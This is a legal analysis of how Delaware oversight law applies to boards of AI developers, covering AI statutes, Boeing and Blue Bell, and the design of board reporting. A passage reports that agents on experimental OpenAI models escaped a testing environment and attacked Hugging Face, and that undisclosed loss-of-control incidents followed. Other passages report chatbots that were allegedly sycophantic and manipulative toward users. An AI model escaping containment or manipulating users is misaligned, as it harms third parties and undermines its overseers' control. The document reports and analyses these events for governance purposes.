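| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Remind users that they are talking to AI; keep a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts | $15,000 a day |

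New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The act's penalties, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) sets out, are low for the large companies it covers, but New York seems to be preparing to use them. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. A board would be acting late if it waited for the first penalty before asking whether the company can report an incident within 72 hours.

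The European Union goes further than either state because its duties depend less on what a developer chooses to promise. The AI Act requires a provider whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, which the act presumes exists above 10^25 training operations. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A Delaware company that sells in Europe must obey European law there, and nothing in Strine's reasoning in Massey limits it to American statutes. But no Delaware judge has yet applied that reasoning to the AI Act, and the duty to "mitigate" leaves directors far more room for honest disagreement than a rule requiring a particular test.

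### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from Microsoft's document of the same name. In it OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving the model a risk tier from one to three for each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models singles out the same four dangers.

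OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The accompanying reports gave no tiers for any of the four dangers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level, under the older framework.

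OpenAI's answer is stronger for cyber risk than for loss of control. A thorough cyber evaluation arguably serves the same purpose as a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI may have had nothing to use in place of a tier for that risk. OpenAI could still show that it had assigned tiers internally, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

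Even if California proved a violation, OpenAI's directors would not automatically be liable. Zurn wrote that courts do not infer bad faith in hindsight when a director believed in good faith that she was acting lawfully. Directors would probably be safe if they asked the company's lawyers about the missing tiers and received a reasoned answer, even if that answer was wrong, but not if they knew the tiers were compulsory and left them unpublished to avoid embarrassment. Directors would also find it harder to say that the question had never come up after the Midas Project's accusation appeared in *Fortune*.

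### Catastrophic harm from a lawful release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in much the same way: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways they list for a model to cause such harm include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's control. SB 53 does not ban the release of a model merely because it carries such a risk. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

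A developer could therefore lawfully release a very dangerous model in California if its framework permitted the release. Suppose a release committee tells the board that a model has a one percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The framework allows releases at that level, and the directors discuss the estimate and approve the release. Under existing cases, the business judgment rule very probably protects them. In the Boeing decision, Zurn quoted an earlier ruling about Goldman Sachs that "legal, if risky, actions" within management's discretion are not red flags of unlawful conduct.

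A plaintiff would have to rely on the extreme case that Glasscock left open. The claim would be strongest if directors knew a catastrophe was likely or arranged not to be told. Directors who expect a release to ruin the company cannot honestly think they are serving it. The argument gets much weaker as the probability falls, because a director may sincerely believe that a small chance of disaster is worth a large expected profit. Directors owe the duty to the corporation, so the deaths of strangers count in an oversight case only through the damage they do to the company, and that damage cannot exceed the company's total value. Public benefit status lets directors give those deaths more weight but does little to require it.

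The statutes also give developers an incentive to publish vague or permissive frameworks, because they must obey whatever they publish. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish material changes, with their reasons, within 30 days. But a board that openly loosens a threshold before a release and gives its reasons is probably making a protected business decision. A stockholder would need evidence that the directors knew the stated reasons were false.

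A model can also do harm before any release committee sees it. In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed their isolation, and said it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It said the incident had not affected its customers' data or services. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during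 testing but had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state's case rests on public nuisance and on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. California also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to the summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A voluntary promise can therefore also create legal risk without SB 53, because a company that tells the public it monitors its models but does not may have deceived its customers.

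Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He was not making an oversight claim, and the state has not sued any director. But the allegations would support an oversight claim by OpenAI's stockholders better than the SolarWinds facts did. Outsiders committed the crime that harmed SolarWinds, whereas OpenAI's own experiment did the damage here, and the state says the company broke the law. The stockholders would still have to show what the directors knew. A release committee might not have told them, because nobody was proposing to release the models, and a reporting system built only around releases would not have covered the danger.

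### Harm to people who use chatbots

Consumer harm fits oversight law more easily than catastrophe does. The injuries have already happened, people have complained about them, and some of the statutes are specific. SB 243 prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide. A company without a protocol breaks the law even if no one dies, and a director can check whether one exists. It is less clear when a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, which the statute defines by its capacity to meet a user's social needs.

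Most of the death and self-harm suits rely on older law. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their teenage son, who they say received explicit instructions from ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs in those suits mainly allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If they prove that, the warnings will be evidence about the release decision itself.

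Law360 reports that in April 2026 a California judge allowed one of these cases to continue, a federal suit against OpenAI by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, despite a parallel state case. In May 2026 the Tech Justice Law Project, which brings such suits, listed another suit, Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, as active. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, told courts that they had agreed in principle to settle several families' claims, including one by Megan Garcia, whose son had died in Florida.

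State governments, like the families, have taken action against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, with ten counts including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform on 1 December. The sale was to include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

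None of these is a derivative suit, because the plaintiffs accuse Altman of harming users, while an oversight claim would accuse him of failing OpenAI. It is also unsettled whether a wrongful death claim based on negligence shows a legal risk of the kind Delaware oversight law covers, because negligence is judge-made law and the oversight cases mostly speak of statutes and regulations. Claims under consumer-protection statutes avoid this problem. A stockholder would therefore do better to build a claim around Florida's deception counts, or a missing suicide protocol, than around a death alone.

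A September 2025 letter to OpenAI's board may matter more than any of the lawsuits. In it, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told the board that the recent deaths were unacceptable and that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex (2025). Delaware's attorney general also supervises the foundation that controls the company. Directors who received the letter could not plausibly claim afterwards that nobody had told them chatbot safety was a legal issue. Whether they had acted in good faith would depend on how they responded.

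### How far the duty should reach

The broadest case for extending the duty comes from scholars who read the 2019 Marchand decision, about contaminated ice cream, as a rule about mission-critical risks in general. Justin Pace and Lawrence Trautman, who teach business law, argued in 2022 that cybersecurity is mission-critical for most large companies and that their boards must monitor it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that can change their own code or training methods, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that a fault in such a system could spread to every product built on it, so even a diversified company could not call the failure local. It also argues that companies omit logs and human approval to save money, which makes the omission deliberate. The post adds that the duty also has a statutory basis for developers under SB 53, because the law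 covers risks from models that companies use internally.

The Stanford Law School post concedes that no court has treated AI safety as mission-critical in this way and that SolarWinds is an obstacle to doing so. The argument from cost is also weaker than it appears. Managers who decline to pay for better monitoring do so deliberately, but Glasscock called deciding how much to spend on a risk the board's ordinary work. The post accepts that a plaintiff would need evidence that directors were told a particular design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead without adequate controls.

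Plaintiffs can find some support in the wording of recent decisions for liability over lawful harms. Zurn described a red flag as a sign that a company was violating the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which seems to include lawful disasters. But she also quoted a 2024 ruling about the credit bureau TransUnion, under which the ignored risks must be obvious and material legal violations, and she discounted many of Boeing's reports partly because they concerned business risk. The "corporate trauma" phrase is therefore a weak basis for a new kind of liability.

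Opponents of a wider duty again object that after an AI disaster, every earlier warning will look decisive in hindsight, and a judge would have to decide whether a one percent risk had been worth taking. AI developers' release committees often write down estimates of danger before a release. This unusual practice answers part of the objection, because a judge would not have to reconstruct what the risk looked like at the time. The judge would still have to decide how much risk was too much, and neither Delaware law nor SB 53 sets a number.

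A further objection is that a wider duty would no longer be about loyalty. Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor, argued in 2019 that oversight liability serves largely to enforce a corporation's obligation to obey the law. Stockholders can authorise directors to take lawful gambles, but not to break the law for profit. Supporters of a wider duty might reply that stockholders cannot authorise a gamble with thousands of lives either. That is a strong moral argument, but stockholders authorise lawful gambles with other people's safety whenever they invest in a carmaker, and legislators decide which of those gambles to forbid.

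Some writers would drop the requirement of actual knowledge. Relying mostly on Australian law, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without approval. "Ought to know" is the language of negligence, which is not enough in Delaware, where liability requires bad faith.

The Stanford Law School post advises general counsel to present the safety of self-modifying systems to the board as a compliance and safety obligation rather than a business risk. That description is accurate for a developer that SB 53 covers. The post also suggests that a mid-sized logistics firm whose routing software rewrites its own code overnight might make a cleaner test case than a leading AI lab, but the opposite seems more likely. If no statute governs the routing software, calling its safety a compliance obligation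 does not make it one, and the firm's directors could rely on SolarWinds.

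## Setting up reports that reach the directors

Under Stone v. Ritter, the most basic breach of the duty of oversight is never trying to set up a system that brings central risks to the board. Two Delaware decisions, about an ice cream maker and an aircraft maker, show what judges look for when stockholders allege this breach. Both companies had safety staff, ran tests and dealt with regulators, but almost none of the resulting information reached the directors.

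### Blue Bell's listeria tests

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and little else. In early 2015 people caught listeria, a dangerous bacterial infection, from its products, and three of them died. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder obtained company records and sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed his oversight claim because it read the claim as a complaint that Blue Bell's safety controls had worked badly, and directors do not breach their oversight duty just because controls work badly.

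On appeal in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) agreed that judges should not grade how well a reporting system worked. But the stockholder's allegations, which the Delaware Supreme Court had to accept at that stage, suggested that the board had never tried to set one up, so the court revived the claim. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. A laboratory reported suspected positives from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014, but the minutes of the board's 29 January meeting do not mention them. The stockholder found only one discussion of food safety before the 2015 recall, in September 2014, when an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

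The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants, employees had safety manuals, outside auditors tested for contamination, and managers briefed the board on "operational issues". Strine thought the manuals and inspections showed only that managers were following routine rules. He added that managers discuss operations at every company's board meetings, so the duty would be a "chimera" if such briefings were enough to meet it.

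An AI developer's directors could easily end up making the same defence, pointing to adversarial testing, outside evaluators, a published safety framework and a release committee. By analogy with Blue Bell, none of these would count as a board-level system if the results reached only managers.

Settled law sets a low standard for board reporting systems. Strine wrote that directors have "great discretion" over the design, and noted that stockholders usually lose these cases because the board had a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or an outside monitor.

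### Boeing before 2019

Boeing had many products to Blue Bell's one, but its directors still faced an oversight claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed. The audit committee had general responsibility for risk but concentrated on financial matters, and no committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The board did not discuss safety regularly. Managers reported on it when they chose to, and passed on mainly favourable or strategic information.

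Zurn still needed a reason to think the directors knew this was inadequate. She found one partly in public statements about safety monitoring that the board had not done. AI companies often advertise their safety oversight too. If a developer boasted that its board had a role in releases when it had none, stockholders could use the boast as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

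### The system Boeing built

The November 2021 settlement of the Boeing case required a new oversight system. Zurn described how that system worked in her August 2026 opinion, after a door plug blew off another Boeing jet.

Boeing's board had twelve members and met at least every two months. At each meeting the board discussed aircraft safety, and managers presented an update on safety and quality in the commercial aircraft division. The chief aerospace safety officer also reported to the board twice a year.

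The settlement also created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, meaning directors without ties to management. Its members had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, and they oversaw aircraft from design to delivery and maintenance. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. A new safety organisation within Boeing reported to both the chief engineer and the committee, so its findings could reach directors without going through the chief engineer.

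The committee received four kinds of recurring report, and the board's Audit Committee received a fifth every year. The last column of this table suggests equivalents for AI models. These are inferences, because no Delaware judge has ruled on an AI reporting system.

| Report at Boeing | What it covered | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register report | Known safety and quality risks, with measurements and progress on fixing them | Test results for models near or above a capability threshold, and the state of their safeguards |
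| In-service safety report | Recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response | Incidents involving released models and models still in testing |
| Implementation report | Progress in running the safety management system, including concerns raised by employees | Whether teams are following the safety framework, including any tests they skipped or shortened |
| Special attention report | Matters that needed the committee's attention, such as a rise in repairs to earlier defects | Disagreements about a release, or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities |
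| Yearly compliance-risk report (to the Audit Committee) | The main legal risks and managers' efforts to reduce them | Compliance with SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and chatbot laws |

The in-service reports were meant to inform directors of significant safety incidents or regulatory action within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. Employees could also raise concerns confidentially through a programme called Speak Up. Directors received figures on the programme, including a fall in the number of reports made through it in 2023.

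The stockholders did not dispute that Boeing had a reporting system, as the law firm Debevoise points out in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), so Zurn did not have to decide how much of that system the law requires. Debevoise calls her opinion one of the most detailed accounts of adequate oversight that a Delaware court has given. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, single out clear committee mandates and escalation channels, but their firm represented Boeing and the directors, so they have an interest in praising the system.

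AmSouth's directors won in Stone v. Ritter with a much simpler reporting system than Boeing's, so an AI developer that copied Boeing's would probably be well above the legal minimum. Boeing's workers still left four bolts out of the door plug while its directors were receiving all these reports, so the developer could still have a disaster.

### Designing reports for model releases

#### What the committee covers

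A committee's charter sets out what it oversees, and one limited to releases would miss incidents during testing, such as the July 2026 escape at OpenAI. Boeing's committee was responsible for aircraft from design onwards. The closest equivalent for an AI model would cover training, internal use, release and later changes. The charter should also list the reports the committee receives and how often, so that managers do not decide each time whether anything is worth reporting.

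Boeing promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. A developer's committee would need members who understand how to test AI models, and at least one who understands security. It would also need someone who can judge the risks to ordinary users, because an expert in machine learning may know very little about suicide prevention or child safety.

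#### What triggers a report

Directors could not read a full report on every release, so companies can use the capability thresholds already in safety frameworks to decide what directors see. A management committee could approve models below a threshold and send directors a regular summary that includes any exceptions. For models above the threshold, the directors' committee would receive a full report before release.

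A rule that managers must tell the board when a model crosses a risk threshold works only if everyone can tell when that has happened. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 developers for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable test. Under such a threshold, managers who want to release a model can decide that its risks are not severe enough to report to the board.

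A report can also reach senior staff without reaching the directors. Amazon's framework required staff to report any evaluation that exceeded a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. These are sensible people to tell, but none of them has to be a director. Blue Bell's managers also received their laboratory results. The framework would need another step to take the result to the board.

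Thresholds for catastrophic abilities would miss most consumer harm. A chatbot that is far from being able to help with a biological weapon can still encourage a teenager to harm himself. Directors therefore need a separate regular report on consumer harm, covering complaints, lawsuits, letters from regulators and signs of distress in users' conversations. The report should also explain any product change that could make a chatbot more flattering or harder to stop using, since the families suing OpenAI allege that the company released GPT-4o despite warnings about these traits.

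#### What the reports contain

Under OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the Safety Advisory Group received a Capabilities Report containing test results and a Safeguards Report setting out the protections the model needed. Anthropic's equivalents went to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received them.

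These reports should show directors which tests staff ran, which ones they skipped, how close the model came to a threshold, what the safeguards depend on and who disagreed with the recommendation. Directors also need to know when the company's own efforts are not working. In 2023 Boeing's Audit Committee learned that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that two years of training and new procedures had not brought meaningful improvement. Debevoise thinks it helped the directors that the reports recorded the risk, the diagnosis of the problem, who was responsible for it and the response.

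Reporting has to continue after release because a model's abilities can grow when users give it better tools or train it further. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months for this reason, but seven of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or less on re-evaluation. Boeing's 24-hour target for reporting serious incidents would suit an AI developer well, because directors would still have time to question managers before New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting to the state.

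SB 53 already requires one report to directors. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage critical safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing does not have to receive the report about it. The quarterly requirement may be the closest AI law comes to prescribing a board-level reporting system. If a covered company's directors had never seen such a report a year after the law took effect, stockholders could allege both that the company lacked a reporting system and that it violated a statute. They would still have to show that the directors knew of the requirement or had deliberately avoided finding out.

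#### Reports from a joint release board

A joint release board needs to report to two sets of directors, and one report would probably serve neither well, because OpenAI's directors need to know whether the model itself is dangerous, while Microsoft's need to know what it could do inside Microsoft's products.

A better arrangement would have each company's members of the joint board report to their own directors' committee every quarter and before the release of any model above the highest threshold. The report would list the models the joint board had reviewed, the conditions it had set and whether the companies had met them, and any models released without review. The joint board may not know about models it was never shown, so each company's staff would have to find them by comparing the board's reviews with the company's release records.

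### Whether safety needs its own committee

Delaware law does not require a separate safety committee. Strine treated a process run by the full board as an alternative, and SolarWinds' directors won after leaving cybersecurity to existing committees. The reasons to have one are mostly practical. Boeing's safety committee met about every six weeks, which would be hard for a full board, and its members had the background to understand what they read. A committee also gives a judge something definite to look for, since both Strine and Zurn counted the lack of one against the directors.

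However, the rest of the board may stop paying attention. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) similarly worry that advisory ethics boards at AI companies can lead other teams to assess risks less thoroughly. They suggest making expectations clear to those teams, which could also work for directors. Boeing avoided the problem by keeping safety on the full board's agenda as well.

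Adding a second committee also divides responsibility, as it did at Boeing, which gave safety to one committee and legal compliance to another. At a developer covered by SB 53, a skipped test is a safety problem and may also violate the law, so each committee could assume that the other was handling it. The charters should state which committee checks whether the company follows its own framework. Some candidates may also refuse to serve, because committee members are probably easier to sue than other directors.

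The advantages of a dedicated committee seem greater for a company whose main business is AI models. Releases come too often for a full board that meets every two months, while a small group of qualified directors can meet at short notice. A diversified company such as Microsoft could reasonably give the work to an existing committee if its charter names model safety and its calendar has time for it. Boeing's old audit committee had a general risk mandate, but its charter did not name airplane safety and its calendar set aside no time for it.

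### What developers have committed to in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 percent against a median of 18 percent. It also scored highest on governance, with 49 percent against a median of 20 percent. A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the 12 would have scored 75 percent on governance, so most of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor had already promised to do.

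The assessors counted three of the 12 companies as having a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent. Anthropic, the third, scored 25 percent. It had no designated committee but got points because its full board approved the safety policy and received the reports. The other nine scored 10 percent or less.

These scores do not measure compliance with Delaware law. Strine would probably have accepted Anthropic's arrangement, because a full board that regularly receives safety reports has a reporting system. Naver's position looks weaker than its score. Its framework gave the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, but Naver scored only 10 percent for reporting to senior managers and the board, so directors could be making that decision with little information. Naver is a South Korean company and is not subject to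 Delaware's rules, but a Delaware board could make the same mistake.

The assessors also looked only at what companies had published, and they caution that written commitments may not match practice. Microsoft was among the nine low scorers, although a committee of its board oversees its responsible AI policies. A low score therefore means that a company's framework did not describe board oversight, though its internal records might.

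The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on "governance and accountability". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D-, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, relying largely on public documents, and four companies did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The category covers more than board committees, so the grades don't establish whether more boards have set one up since December 2025, but they suggest that written governance remained weak at most developers.

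### How a reporting system fails

Having a committee does not by itself protect directors from an oversight claim. Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had already admitted to weaknesses in its financial reporting, but its audit committee met only occasionally and briefly. In Hughes v. Hu (2020), the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight claim against Kandi's directors to proceed because the facts suggested that they had not made a good faith effort to oversee the company's financial reporting. A court could reach the same conclusion about an AI safety committee that met once a year, for less than an hour, while the company released a dozen advanced models.

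Managers can also bypass a working committee. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing technology. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of its 11 members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. That board was advisory and its members were not directors, but a release committee is just as ineffective if executives can announce a product before the committee has met.

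The wording of OpenAI's framework leaves a similar gap. The framework gave the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and let the committee require reports from executives as necessary. Executives could also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. A right to ask for reports is weaker than a rule that executives must send them, because directors may not know what to ask about. Blue Bell's directors could presumably have asked for the listeria results at any time. If OpenAI's committee does receive regular reports, the wording matters much less, since a court would look at what the directors received.

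Even regular reports can mislead if executives choose what goes into them. Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit but not about the positive listeria tests. Directors have a strong defence if managers deceived them. Strine cited a case in which the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors because managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn disregarded several employees' accounts of retaliation because the stockholders had not shown that the board knew of them or had in bad faith failed to set up a system that would have told it. Executives who withhold information are in a worse position, because officers also owe a duty of oversight.

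Directors who know that their reports are filtered and leave them that way cannot count on this defence. They can make filtering harder by having the head of safety testing present results in person, meeting that person without the chief executive, and having the original test summaries attached to management's version. Outside evaluators could send their findings straight to the committee. None of the 12 frameworks committed the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, according to Stelling and colleagues, so directors should find out whether managers edited a report before relying on it.

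A joint release board can do careful work without reporting to either company's directors. The Deployment Safety Board may have been an example, since nothing public shows that either company's directors saw its findings. Each company's directors might have assumed that the other's were watching, and staff at both might have thought a joint approval made a report to their own directors unnecessary. If neither company's directors had ever arranged to hear from the joint board, stockholders of each company could argue that their directors had failed in the same way as Blue Bell's.

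That argument would probably be stronger against OpenAI's directors than Microsoft's, because models are OpenAI's main product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. Microsoft has many other businesses, and its own product reviews may have given its directors another source of information. They would still need to show that somebody reported the results to them.

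## Telling a red flag from a routine warning, and responding to it

Most of the bad news in regular safety reports does not oblige directors to act, but a red flag does. Delaware judges have defined red flags mainly by rejecting stockholders' examples, including many in the August 2026 decision about the door plug that blew off a Boeing jet.

The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from three years of reports to Boeing's board and its committees. The warnings covered inexperienced workers, faulty parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft, repairs and out-of-order work, poor control of tools, retaliation against safety staff and bad record-keeping. The stockholders argued that nearly every update was a red flag, but Zurn found no red flags.

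### The tests in the Boeing decision

Zurn dismissed different warnings for different reasons, so a warning that fails any one of her tests is probably not a red flag.

Many of the warnings concerned business risk rather than legal risk. The board knew that Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic and that the fuselages it bought often needed repair. These problems made mistakes more likely, but the directors could not tell from them that Boeing was breaking the law.

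A warning also has to reach the directors in enough detail for them to see what is wrong. Probably the most relevant warning the stockholders cited failed this test. The door plug blew off because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Federal rules required a record of the removal, but the workers made none. In 2022 and 2023 the Audit Committee read that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing letters of investigation and compliance notices. The stockholders said these concerned missing removal records, but they had inferred that from a later plea agreement and could not show that the directors knew what the letters were about.

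Zurn also asked whether managers were already dealing with the problem. The directors knew about the false certifications on the production line, a legal compliance matter, and knew that retraining had not reduced them. But managers had studied the causes and run two corrective plans. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were "working up and iteratively addressing", which did not require the board to step in. This is the most debatable part of her decision, because the violations had continued for years. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, lawyers at Fried Frank, think she took a narrower view of red flags than other recent judges (*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*).

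The warning must also be closely enough connected to the harm that followed. Boeing's directors had read about debris above the company's own limits, unapproved parts, lost tools and pressure on employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. The stockholders alleged that these problems could make aircraft less safe in general, but not that any of them had contributed to the blowout.

Finally, the need to act must be "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty", a phrase Zurn took from a 2020 ruling about the insurer MetLife. This requirement links the warning to bad faith, since a director who overlooks an ambiguous warning may only have been careless.

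Zurn called the warnings that fell short of being red flags "yellow flags," a term from a 2016 case about the bank Capital One. Directors still have to pay attention to them. A yellow flag could turn red if managers stopped working on the problem or if a general risk became a known violation, though that is an inference from her reasoning.

Most of these tests come from earlier Court of Chancery rulings and are well established there. The Delaware Supreme Court has also held that a red flag must be visible to a careful observer. How Zurn applied the tests to Boeing is the view of one judge, who was by then a Supreme Court justice sitting temporarily in the lower court. In August it was unclear whether the pension funds that had sued could appeal, according to AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout*. No appeal had been publicly reported by early December. Delaware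 normally allows 30 days from a final judgment, so the ruling probably stands, but a lawyer should check the court's docket before relying on it.

### Remedies that fail or come late

Delaware law usually protects directors who tried to fix a problem and failed. Zurn quoted a 2021 ruling about a data breach at Marriott, in which the court wrote that a failed attempt "generally cannot implicate bad faith", and another ruling that rejected complaints about the timing or success of a remedy. Boeing had also slowed down when it ran into trouble. It had planned to build 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month by the end of 2022, but postponed that target to mid-2023. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in the struggling supplier that made the fuselages.

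This protection does not cover directors who delay to protect revenue. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a claim proceed against directors who had taken a year and a half to end an unlawful practice. As Yim and his co-authors explain, she understood the board to have delayed so that the bank could plan how to replace the lost revenue. She also held that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag, and that several warnings could together amount to one even if none was enough alone.

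An AI developer that takes six months to fix a difficult safeguard is in a position like Boeing's. If it knows it is breaking its legally binding safety framework but keeps selling the model until a replacement can earn as much, its directors look more like those of Regions Bank.

The Boeing stockholders also argued for stiffer liability because the company had reformed after two crashes and then failed again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026). Zurn applied the ordinary standard, under which an earlier disaster still matters because it affects what directors know. If the same safeguard fails twice, directors will find it harder to describe the second warning as a general risk.

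### Whether good reporting helps plaintiffs

The stockholders found their 95 pages of warnings largely in Boeing's own documents, which they obtained through a books-and-records demand. A cautious director might conclude that a board is safer if it hears less.

Zurn thought the stockholders' theory risked turning the depth of Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Oversight law is meant to make directors monitor their companies, so it would make little sense to punish them for doing so. She also repeated a line from Boeing's lawyers: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Larkin, Bookout and Bannon's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* reads the decision as treating the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their duty. A board that cut back its reporting would also be more vulnerable to the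 kind of claim Blue Bell's directors faced.

Her answer is persuasive about the volume of reporting but less so about its precision. The FAA letters did not count as red flags partly because the directors had only a vague description of them, which could tempt managers to keep descriptions vague. But a director who sees that a regulator is investigating and deliberately avoids asking why comes close to the conscious failure to monitor described in Stone v. Ritter.

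### Clovis Oncology

Full reports can count against directors who do nothing about them. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and was relying mostly on Roci, a lung cancer drug it was racing to get approved before a rival from AstraZeneca. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) let an oversight claim against the company's directors proceed.

Clovis had adopted a standard trial protocol that measured the share of patients whose tumours shrank. According to the stockholders, the protocol counted a patient only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. In June 2014 managers reported a rate of 58 percent to the board and said it would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which meant it included unconfirmed results. A later board slide marked the rate "Unconfirmed". Another compared Roci's rate, which mixed confirmed and unconfirmed results, with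 the rival's confirmed rate.

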